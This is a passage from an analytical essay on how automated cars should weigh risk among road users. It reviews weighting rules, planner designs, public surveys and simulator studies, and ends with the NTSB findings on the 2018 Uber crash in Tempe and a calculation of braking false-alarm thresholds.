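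### More protection for people on foot, less for those who create danger

Some rules give some people's risk more weight than others'. To protect pedestrians and cyclists, a designer can minimise w_1R_1 + … + w_nR_n, where R_i is person i's risk and the weight w_i is greater than 1 for pedestrians and cyclists and equal to 1 for everyone else.

A good harm formula already reflects how easily a person gets hurt. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) treats a collision as severe above a speed difference of 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian and 10.6 m/s for people in a car hit from behind by another car. At 8 m/s, a collision is therefore severe only for the pedestrian. Giving pedestrians extra weight because they are fragile would count their fragility twice.

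The better argument for giving pedestrians extra weight is that people who choose to travel in heavy, fast machines impose risks on pedestrians that pedestrians do not impose on them. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. It therefore seems fair for people in vehicles to accept more of the remaining risk. This supports protecting a pedestrian at some risk to the driver behind, even if the two would suffer equal harm.

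Protecting fragile people can also penalise people who take precautions. Evans and colleagues discuss an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider does less harm, but it gives other riders a reason not to wear a helmet. Hitting the other rider looks like punishment for breaking a safety rule. A designer can avoid part of the problem by basing the weight on the type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist, and ignoring what each person wears.

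Responsibility points towards the opposite adjustment. Each person gets a number r_i, from 0 for someone who did nothing to create the danger to just under 1 for someone almost wholly responsible, and the car minimises

(1 − r_1)R_1 + … + (1 − r_n)R_n

One argument for placing more of the risk on people who act recklessly is fairness, since it seems wrong for a careful person to be harmed because of a reckless one. Another is deterrence, since pedestrians who know that automated cars always stop may walk out in front of them whenever they like.

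To assign responsibility, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the area that each road user can reach physically and legally in the next few seconds. If a collision happens in a place that someone could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, that person is responsible for it. They also give every motor vehicle a small share of the responsibility according to its mass, and consider how much room each party had to avoid the crash.

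The calculation identifies who broke a rule, but the reason for breaking it may matter just as much. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly is different from one who is running for their life, and that a car can't be expected to know everything relevant. Giving rule-breakers a lower weight may also be disproportionate, because jaywalking normally leads to a fine at worst, while the lower weight could lead to a broken leg. A defender can reply that the car is not punishing anyone, since somebody has to bear the risk and the person who created it has the weakest complaint. That reply is persuasive when the harms are about equal, but much less so when sparing a careful person from a bruise would seriously injure a careless one.

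### A cap on anyone's risk

All the rules so far allow one person's risk to be as high as the formula requires. A cap forbids any manoeuvre that breaks the condition

R_i ≤ R_max for every person i

and leaves another rule to choose among the rest. For example, a car may have to stay behind a cyclist because overtaking would put the cyclist above the limit, however much time its passengers would save. This gives everyone some protection that a benefit to others cannot buy. It is also familiar, since speed limits and minimum following distances already restrict how much danger drivers may cause. Geisslinger and colleagues add that a published number would let people debate how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

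The cap on risk cannot be zero, or the car would never move. A limit on each manoeuvre also doesn't limit a person's total risk over time. Suppose each passing car may impose a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury. Someone who crosses in front of 200 such cars a day is exposed to that risk about 73,000 times a year, for a total chance of about 0.7 percent. A limit for a whole fleet, or for each hour a person spends near traffic, would fit the moral argument better, but no single car could enforce it.

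A cap also doesn't help choose between options when all of them exceed it, which is common once a crash is unavoidable. It is mostly useful earlier, for keeping the car out of such situations.

### Priority to the people inside

A car that gives priority to its own occupants minimises R_car alone, or gives it a weight greater than 1. The simplest argument for this is that people will not buy a car that might sacrifice them, so a less partial car could save fewer lives overall. Evans and colleagues add the moral argument that passengers may see the car as acting on their behalf, and that most people think it is acceptable for drivers to care more about their own children than about strangers.

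Other people on the road never agreed to let cars favour their occupants, and Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma argument suggests that even passengers are worse off if every car does so. It is easier to defend a limited version, in which the car may favour its occupants in minor matters but not when that would seriously endanger someone outside.

How much risk an impartial car adds for its occupants is partly an empirical question. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* can minimise the automated car's risk, other people's risk or, in its collective setting, the average of the two. It estimates risk from each road user's viewpoint. Overtaking through another driver's blind spot, for example, may be low-risk from the automated car's viewpoint but high-risk for the other driver, who cannot predict what the car will do.

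The study simulated 683 situations, including 547 at T-junctions and 65 from recorded traffic on a US motorway. Compared with the planner that considered only its own risk, the collective planner raised its own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The planner that ignored its own risk did worst overall, because it put itself in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

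This suggests that moderate impartiality adds little risk for passengers. Li and Okhrin's full training method even lowered the car's own risk. But the other vehicles in the 2026 study did not react to the automated car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements. Because the risk measure includes that uncertainty, some of the improvement may mean that the car was more predictable, not that fewer people would have been hurt.

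### Five principles in one planner

Geisslinger and colleagues think no single rule is enough, so their planner combines five: least total risk, equal risk, priority to the worst-off, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. The maximum comes first and normally removes any candidate trajectory that exceeds it. For each trajectory that remains, the planner calculates four numbers:

- J_B, the average risk;
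- J_E, the average difference between pairs of people;
- J_M, the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1;
- J_R, the part of the risk that falls on people because of their own responsibility.

It then combines them into a single score for risk:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B and J_R share a weight so that the planner never gains by endangering a responsible person for no benefit. However, the printed formulas divide only J_B by the number of road users. With three road users and r = 0.5, the two terms together multiply a responsible person's risk by 1/3 − 1/2. This factor is negative, so the terms would reward the planner for increasing that person's risk. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would fix this.

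Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the automated car's risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weights. All three planners drove through 2,000 simulated situations from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, while others were artificial and deliberately dangerous. Since most risks were close to zero, the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users.

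Both planners that considered risk were safer for everyone than the standard one. The ethical planner left the automated car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but significantly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk because a crash hurts them more. The simulated crashes supported this result less clearly, since the harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

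The experiment did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users could not respond to the car. It also compared three planners only as wholes, so it cannot show which of the other principles made the difference. A planner that only minimised average risk might have done just as well.

### What could justify the weights

Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash that would cause a harm of 0.5 to a pedestrian and 0.05 to the people in the car. The average risk J_B is 0.000275. The worst-off term J_M ignores probability, so with the exponent γ = 1 it is 0.5, about 1,800 times as large. Raising γ to about 12 makes the two terms roughly equal. But choosing such a high exponent is a strong moral claim, because a harm of 0.9 then counts more than 1,000 times as much as a harm of 0.5.

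The principles are also hard to reconcile. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports an objection from the scholars Kirchmair and Paulo that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these may directly oppose each other in certain situations. Rawls's argument, for instance, gives the worst-off person priority over a higher total. It doesn't support giving the worst-off term a quarter of the weight, because if the argument succeeds, that term should not compete with the total at all. If the argument fails, the term needs another defence.

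One reply is that designers should hedge between moral theories because they do not know which is right. This is reasonable, but the weights should then reflect each theory's plausibility, and few people could defend exact numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus and propose studies of user preferences as a first step towards it. Their co-author Poszler (2024) proposes another decision model in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* and lists the value-laden terms in the model that engineers still need to define.

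Designers could also report how far each weight can change before the car behaves differently. If the car brakes the same way for any weight between 0.5 and 3, people who prefer different weights in that range can still agree about the braking. If the braking changes between 1.0 and 1.1, the designers need a much better reason for the weight they chose.

### Road users with claims of different strength

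Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory starts from people's claims on the car instead of a sum of harms. Everyone near the car has a claim to safety, and the claim is stronger the more seriously a crash would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a rank for how socially acceptable it is to give their claim priority. The valence affects how much weight the car gives the claim.

Their example ranks people by age and type of road user. Pedestrians under 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, then young and old passengers, and other adults last. They present these settings as illustrations, not recommendations, and note that German ethics rules forbid distinctions by age. Ranking people only by whether they are pedestrians, cyclists or passengers would avoid that problem.

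A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the people inside the car and those outside:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence, unless this would put the car's own passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the car's own passengers, unless this would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

In the worked example, the car must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall:

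| Speed of the automated car | Speed difference with oncoming car, pedestrian and wall (m/s) | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 23.1, 14.1, 14.2 | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | 14.9, 5.6, 6.1 | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every option carries a severe risk, so the exception in each profile applies and each car does the opposite of what its profile's name suggests. The altruistic car runs over a child to protect its passengers, while the egoistic car drives into a wall. At the lower speed, the egoistic car hits the child because a speed difference of 5.6 m/s is below the limit for a severe risk. NHTSA would presumably object, since it regards any impact with a pedestrian as intolerable.

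Fixed thresholds cause these reversals, and a gradual trade-off would avoid them. The theory's advantage is that it compares individuals' claims without adding them together, so many minor injuries cannot outweigh one death. Its drawback is that it may give too little weight to how many people are harmed. Hitting three people could be as acceptable as hitting one if the strongest individual claim is the same in both cases.

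Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that a car using the theory does not make ethical decisions, because it has no understanding of dignity or justice and only follows limits that people have set. The aim is to match the car's behaviour to the moral expectations of the people it affects, but the theory does not specify whose expectations should prevail if they conflict.

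### Hitting the car ahead or being hit from behind

Suppose cars 1 and 2 weigh two tonnes each and car 3 weighs one tonne. Car 3 has been following too closely. If car 2 brakes gently, it hits car 1 at a closing speed of 6 m/s. If it brakes hard, car 3 hits it at 5.4 m/s. Sidorenko and colleagues' formula gives these harms in metres per second:

| Option for car 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Total |
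|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently and hit car 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Brake hard and be hit by car 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

If both crashes are certain, the harms can stand in for risks, and the seven rules give different answers:

| Rule | Score for gentle braking | Score for hard braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 6 | 5.4 | Hard |
| Priority to the worst-off | 3 | 3.6 | Gentle |
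| Equal risk | 2 | 2.4 | Gentle |
| More protection for pedestrians and cyclists | None involved | None involved | No preference |
| Less protection for the close follower (r = 0.5) | 6 | 3.6 | Hard |
| Cap of 3.5 on anyone's harm | Allowed | Forbidden | Gentle |
| Priority to car 2's occupants | 3 | 1.8 | Hard |

Three rules favour gentle braking and three favour hard braking. The cap's result depends on its level, since a cap of 4 would allow both options and a cap of 2 would allow neither. If car 3 were a motorcycle, a rule that protected vulnerable road users would also favour gentle braking. In the earlier case where the total harms were practically equal, a modest discount for the close follower would have decided the matter.

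Combining the rules does not remove the disagreement. With equal weights, γ = 1 and these harms instead of the planner's own scale, the average, equality and worst-off terms add up to 7 for gentle braking and 7.8 for hard braking. The responsibility term, divided by the number of cars, subtracts 1.2 × r from the total for hard braking. The car chooses the lower total, so it brakes gently unless the follower's r is above two thirds. Whether the car ahead or the car behind is hit therefore depends on a blame value that nobody knows how to measure so precisely.

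Applying the responsibility rule to car 2 has the perverse effect of giving less weight to a crash because it would be car 2's own fault, even though the crash would harm people in car 1 who did nothing wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues hold the vehicle behind responsible for a rear-end crash, so if car 2 hits car 1, the harm to car 2's occupants should count for less. With the same r for both followers, the scores become 7 − r and 7.8 − 1.2r, and gentle braking is preferred at any r below 1. A defensible rule would discount only the risk to other people who created the danger, not the harm from a crash that the automated car itself chooses to cause.

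That discount needs limits. A short gap may not be the fault of car 3's driver, since car 2 may have just moved in front. The automated car could check this by recording the gap over the previous several seconds. A discount for the whole car would also reduce a child passenger's protection as much as the driver's, even though the child did not choose the following distance.

Car 2 also has some responsibility for what happens before the emergency. When it notices a car following too closely, it can drop back from the car ahead. With enough room in front, it can avoid hitting car 1 while braking gently enough for car 3 to stop too, and then all seven rules can lead to the same choice.

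## What surveys and human ratings say about the weights

Since 2015, researchers have studied how the public wants automated cars to distribute harm, mostly by asking who should die in an unavoidable crash. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers ask how a car should handle small risks, which is closer to the question of how hard to brake.

### Approving of one car and buying another

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of about 1,900 US residents. In the basic scenario, an automated car will kill pedestrians unless it swerves and kills its own passenger.

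In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23 percent. Under a rule that minimizes total harm and weights everyone equally, those two deaths would be equally bad, so people must have given some extra weight either to the passenger or to staying on course. We can't tell which from this scenario, because the passenger dies only if the car swerves.

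People were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers, and 19 if it would sacrifice them both to save more people. Most people also opposed a law requiring cars to minimise casualties. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one subject to such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

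People were answering about imaginary purchases at a time when few people had ridden in an automated car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes may change. Still, the answers depended heavily on the question, with people favouring close to equal weights when asked which car was more moral and extra weight for passengers when asked which they would buy.

### The Moral Machine and the missing option

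The best-known study is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Volunteers on their website chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes the design. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status, the number of victims, and whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians.

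The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Far Eastern and Islamic countries. The Southern cluster, mainly Central and South American countries, had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker one for people over animals. People in poorer countries were more willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, so a harm weight that is lower for rule-breakers might be popular in one country and not in another.

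None of these results is a harm weight. As *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains, the experiment measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities of being spared. If people spare the pedestrian in 55 percent of choices and the passenger in 45 percent, the preference is 0.10. This means that slightly more choices favoured pedestrians, not that a pedestrian's injury should count 1.1 times as much as a passenger's.

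The two-option format can also produce an apparent preference that most participants reject. If 80 percent of participants think sex should make no difference and choose at random, while 20 percent always save the woman, women survive in 60 percent of choices, and the result looks like a general preference for saving women. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made a similar objection in *Nature* in 2020 and found that people favoured treating both sides equally when given that option. This finding supports giving everyone the same weight regardless of age, sex or status, but it does not settle how a car should weigh one pedestrian against two drivers.

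The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* points to disturbing results, such as preferences for executives over homeless people and for fit people over obese ones. It adds that Awad and colleagues cautioned against treating the results as a simple guide to what cars should do. The sample is also weak because participants chose to visit the site and could play as often as they liked.

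### Small risks instead of certain deaths

The most common objection to these dilemmas is that they leave out uncertainty. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested whether uncertainty matters by asking 1,011 US residents to judge one dilemma each. In one set of dilemmas, an empty self-driving car reaches a point where the road narrows and must endanger either five road workers or one. The chance of an accident is always 1 percent with the single worker, and 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 percent with the five.

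With equal chances, 90 percent preferred to endanger the single worker, and this share fell gradually as the risk to the five fell. Answers were almost the same in a matching set about a runaway trolley, where Krügel reports that 49 percent still chose to sacrifice the one when the five had an 80 percent chance of survival. Both options then cause the same expected number of deaths (5 × 0.2 = 1), so equal weights would predict an even split. But if everybody had been minimising expected deaths, the share would have stayed near its maximum until that point, so equal weights fit the average answer better than they fit individual respondents.

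In a later experiment, people could choose a compromise. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, an article with the same title as the thesis, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants moved the car left or right in 99 steps. A collision was least likely in the middle, and moving the car towards either road user made a collision with that road user more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

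People moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two steps for each extra passenger. With five people on one side and one on the other, that is about nine steps from the middle. They did almost the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up test, 92 percent knew that the middle was safest for them, so confusion does not explain the result.

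The harm weight implied by the nine steps depends on how fast the risk rises. If the probability of hitting either side grows by 10 percent with each step towards it, a person who moves the car nine steps is treating five deaths as roughly five times as bad as one. If it grows by 4 percent, the same person is treating them as only about twice as bad. Participants saw the probabilities as red bars, not numbers, so the experiment shows the direction of their preference more clearly than its size.

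*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended this work to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability, and the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues found between approving of a car and wanting to ride in it disappeared. People accept a slightly higher risk more easily than certain death, and everyday driving involves slightly higher risks far more often. The participants had nothing at stake, though, and Krügel and Uhl had suggested in 2024 that future participants should lose money if "their" car crashes.

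The results give less support to extra weight for people outside cars. In the German study, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could be due to chance. In the eight-country study, participants gave cyclists no extra weight beyond what their greater vulnerability would explain. Cyclists may still deserve extra protection because they endanger others less, but the participants in these studies did not apply that argument.

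### Staying in lane and braking

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019), a study of emergency stops, comes closest to the running case. It reports two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, an automated car could either brake hard in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit someone. Some participants were told the probabilities, while others were told that they were unknown.

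Known probabilities changed people's answers considerably, while unknown ones had less effect. According to Mobility Lab, 70 percent chose to stay in the lane when the chance of hitting a bystander by swerving was unknown. When the person ahead was known to be at greater risk than the bystander, 66 percent wanted an automated car to swerve, and 75 percent wanted a human driver to. Meder and colleagues conclude that people consider an emergency stop in the lane a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss.

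In the second experiment, people judged a car after it had hit someone. Knowing about the bad outcome affected their view of the emergency stop less than their view of the swerve. A manufacturer could therefore expect more understanding after a crash if its car had made an emergency stop, the usual response, instead of swerving.

Many people therefore seem to regard braking hard in the lane as normal, which makes it harder to justify Wang and colleagues' description of full braking as "non-ethical". But these experiments compared braking with swerving, and no vehicle was following closely. People might think differently if they knew that slightly gentler braking would prevent a rear-end crash. Krügel's thesis mentions braking strategies that shift risk between the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind as an everyday ethical problem, but its experiments only test sideways movements.

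### What people do at the wheel

Driving simulators might reveal more than questionnaires because people have to act. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants driving a virtual car generally hit the smaller group. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) review this and other experiments in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*. They report that the 189 participants were more willing to sacrifice themselves when doing so would save at least five others. In a different experiment, with 105 people, a simple model that gave each person, animal or object a fixed value predicted most choices. Fitting such a model is close to estimating a harm weight, though people became less consistent when they had to decide quickly.

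Very short decision times produce a different pattern. Samuel and colleagues gave 32 drivers about two seconds to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, and only 43 percent hit the one. In another version the alternative path was empty, yet only 62.5 percent avoided the five. Presumably nobody thinks it better to hit five people than no one, so the drivers' behaviour reflects their reactions more than their values.

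A driver's habit can also look like a moral choice. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested 31 students in a simulator at about 35 mph (56 km/h). A bus and a truck approached in the other lane, and the rear vehicle pulled out into the student's path. Avoiding the bus counted as the choice that saved more lives. Students avoided it about 60 percent of the time on average, but the rate was 80 percent when that meant going straight or steering right and 40 percent when it meant steering left. Drivers in the United States keep to the right, so swerving right takes them away from oncoming traffic, and a habit of swerving that way may explain much of the result.

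The simulator held the car at a constant speed, so the students could not brake. This made the dilemma unavoidable, but it also ruled out the response most drivers would have tried first.

### Stories and videos give different answers

The way researchers present a traffic scene can reverse the result. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists about ordinary situations, such as a parent deciding whether to stop at a yellow light while driving a child to school. About half read a story, and the rest watched a computer-generated video of the same events. They rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

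| What happened | Average rating, written story | Average rating, video |
|---|---|---|
| The driver kept the traffic rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| The driver broke it | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| A minor collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

People who read the stories preferred the driver who broke the rule, while people who watched the videos preferred the driver who kept it. A collision lowered the ratings by about two points in the stories and made no clear difference in the videos. A developer who used these ratings to set a responsibility weight could give rule-breakers less weight based on the videos but more based on the stories. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation, but their experiment cannot confirm this.

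The ethicists' ratings also did not differ significantly according to which moral theory they preferred. This gives some hope of agreement about ordinary driving, though the scenes were mild and no one had to choose who should be hurt.

### A reward model trained on two people's ratings

*The Ethical Decision Head*, from August 2026, describes an experiment that trained a driving policy on human ratings. The experiment used 200 imaginary emergencies, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each was a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians straight ahead, to the left and to the right.

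The policy could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers blocked braking and accelerating because they designed the system to take over only when braking could not prevent a collision. But braking can still make an unavoidable collision much less severe, so the experiment left out the decision that matters most for a braking policy.

A rulebook defined the correct answer under two moral theories. The "utilitarian" answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant steering left in 100 emergencies, going straight in 60 and steering right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. A program that ignored its input could therefore get every Kantian answer right, and the researchers used this version only to check that their software worked. The rule is also a poor reading of Kant, because a duty not to use people merely as a means gives a driver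 no reason to hit someone when the next lane is empty.

The human ratings came from two people at a college who had no formal training in these theories. They saw pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one of each pair. A reward model, which is a network that gives each manoeuvre a score, learned to predict their choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

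R_A and R_B are the scores of manoeuvres A and B. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a rater will prefer A. The driving policy was then trained for two million steps, with the learned score as the largest part of its reward.

The policy trained on the ratings gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test emergencies, or 42.5 percent. Always swerving left would have given the utilitarian answer in half of the full set. A policy trained directly on the simulated environment's reward, instead of the ratings, reached a peak of 90.3 percent. That figure is not fully comparable with the 42.5 percent because it is the high point of a training curve. It also cannot be the score from a single run through the 40 test cases, since 36 correct answers would give 90.0 percent and 37 would give 92.5.

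The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and preferred inaction to redirecting harm to someone else, and that the policy accurately learned these values. A simpler explanation is that the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental features of a small set of ratings rather than a pattern that holds in new cases.

Two details favour the simpler explanation. The utilitarian answer counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would usually match it. Self-sacrifice therefore cannot easily explain why the policy got so many answers wrong. The policy also swerved right but never left. A tendency to avoid steering harm towards people should discourage swerving in both directions, and self-sacrifice gives no obvious reason to avoid only the left.

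The training record supports the same conclusion. The learned score levelled off while performance measured against the rulebook kept getting worse, which the researchers attribute in the graph's caption to overfitting to noise in the ratings. They had already reduced the frequency of reward model updates to limit this problem. They do not report how often the two raters chose self-sacrifice, which would be the most direct evidence for their conclusion.

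The raters may still have had the preferences that the researchers describe. The researchers could test this by holding back some of the ratings and checking whether the reward model predicts them. They could also swap left and right in every emergency. If the policy had learned a moral preference, its choices should swap too. More raters would help, since the researchers acknowledge that two people cannot represent the public.

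### Whether opinion can justify a weight

Suppose a much better survey found that most people want a pedestrian's injury to count twice as much as a driver's. The argument that this would not justify the weight has three steps:

1. The survey shows what people believe the weight should be.
2. Most people can believe something that is mistaken or unfair.
3. The designer therefore needs a reason for the weight besides its popularity.

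Krügel's thesis collects several versions of this objection. Björn Lundgren points out that people's preferences may be racist. Sven Nyholm argues that an ethical discussion has to assess the arguments for each option, but a survey records only which option people prefer. Nyholm and others add that attitudes may change once people have experience with automated cars.

The objection is right that public agreement does not make a weight fair. Moral Machine respondents, for example, preferred to spare executives over homeless people, and that weight would not be fair even if everyone agreed with it. But opinion can matter in other ways.

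One issue is legitimacy, meaning whether the people who set a weight have the right to impose it on others. Krügel and Uhl refer to contract theories, under which imposing a risk is acceptable only if the people affected have agreed to it. They suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as collective agreement. Survey respondents also answer before they know what situation they will be in, so their answers may reflect their principles better than their actions in an emergency would.

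A survey is a weak form of agreement, however. Participants who wanted the car to stay in the middle did not agree to the average position, and people outside the sample were not asked. It would be more persuasive if each affected group accepted the same weight. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* provides a little evidence of this. Participants judged crashes from the viewpoint of a car occupant, a pedestrian or an observer. When the choice was between occupants and pedestrians, judgements of self-driving cars were similar from all three viewpoints, while judgements of human drivers depended on the viewpoint.

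Opinion also affects whether people accept automated cars. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a 2025 laboratory study, 34 participants rated an AI's decision as more acceptable when it matched their own. An unpopular weight could therefore put people off safer cars, the danger Bonnefon and colleagues describe.

The third way is through reasonable expectations. Road users rely on one another to behave predictably, and a driver who expects the car ahead to brake in its lane chooses a following distance based on that. A car that brakes in a way nobody expects can create danger even if its harm weights are fair. Surveys are good evidence here because what people expect is a fact about them. These expectations also give a developer a reason to take them into account whether or not the majority is morally right.

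A survey about braking could test all three. It would ask the same people to imagine being in the front, middle and rear cars in turn, describe likely injuries instead of certain deaths, and let them choose how hard the middle car brakes. It would also offer equal treatment as an option and ask people for their reasons. If people imagining themselves in the rear car accepted a weight that put more of the risk on them, a developer could cite their agreement and reasons to defend that weight.

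## What braking decisions on public roads have revealed

In surveys and simulations of braking, the hazard is nearly always real. On public roads, software often can't tell whether a hazard is real, so the car's response depends heavily on the alarm threshold. Engineers also set margins, such as how fast the car approaches a place where a child might run out. Both settings affect who bears the risk, but they seldom look like a choice between victims.

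### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

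| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Predicted that she was stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same two predictions in turn |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
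| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and started a gradual slowdown |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

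The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It had some reason to worry about traffic behind. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The investigators do not state how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

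After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it slowed gradually and alerted the operator, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The rule for hard braking therefore gave no weight to the difference between a collision at 39 mph and one at 20.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. According to a separate calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 20 to 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph (32 km/h), but with Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have been more than 30 mph.

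The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency brake avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real brake might have performed worse.

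The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators were among the contributing factors it listed. Uber had accepted that its software would miss some hazards and relied on a person to catch them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on.

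### The cost of a false alarm

Uber's worry about needless braking was legitimate, and every automated car needs some answer to it. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, B the harm that hard braking would prevent if it is, and F the expected harm that hard braking causes to people in and behind the car. Hard braking reduces expected harm if

p × B > F

The alarm threshold that minimises expected harm is therefore F / B. Suppose B, the harm from hitting a pedestrian, is 0.5, and one hard stop in 50 leads to a rear-end crash with a harm of 0.05. F, the expected harm from a hard stop, is then 0.001, and the car should brake if there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that the pedestrian is there. If a motorcyclist is close behind, the chance of a rear-end crash might be one in ten and the harm 0.3, which would raise F to 0.03 and the threshold to 6 percent. Giving twice as much weight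 to harm to the people behind would double both thresholds.

For a whole fleet, the same exchange appears as a count of missed hazards and needless stops. Suppose the cars encounter 100,000 doubtful objects, of which ten are people in danger. Engineers are comparing two thresholds, using the first example's harm figures and ignoring the few justified stops:

| Threshold | People missed | Needless hard stops | Harm to people ahead | Harm to people behind | Total harm |
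|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High | 2 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

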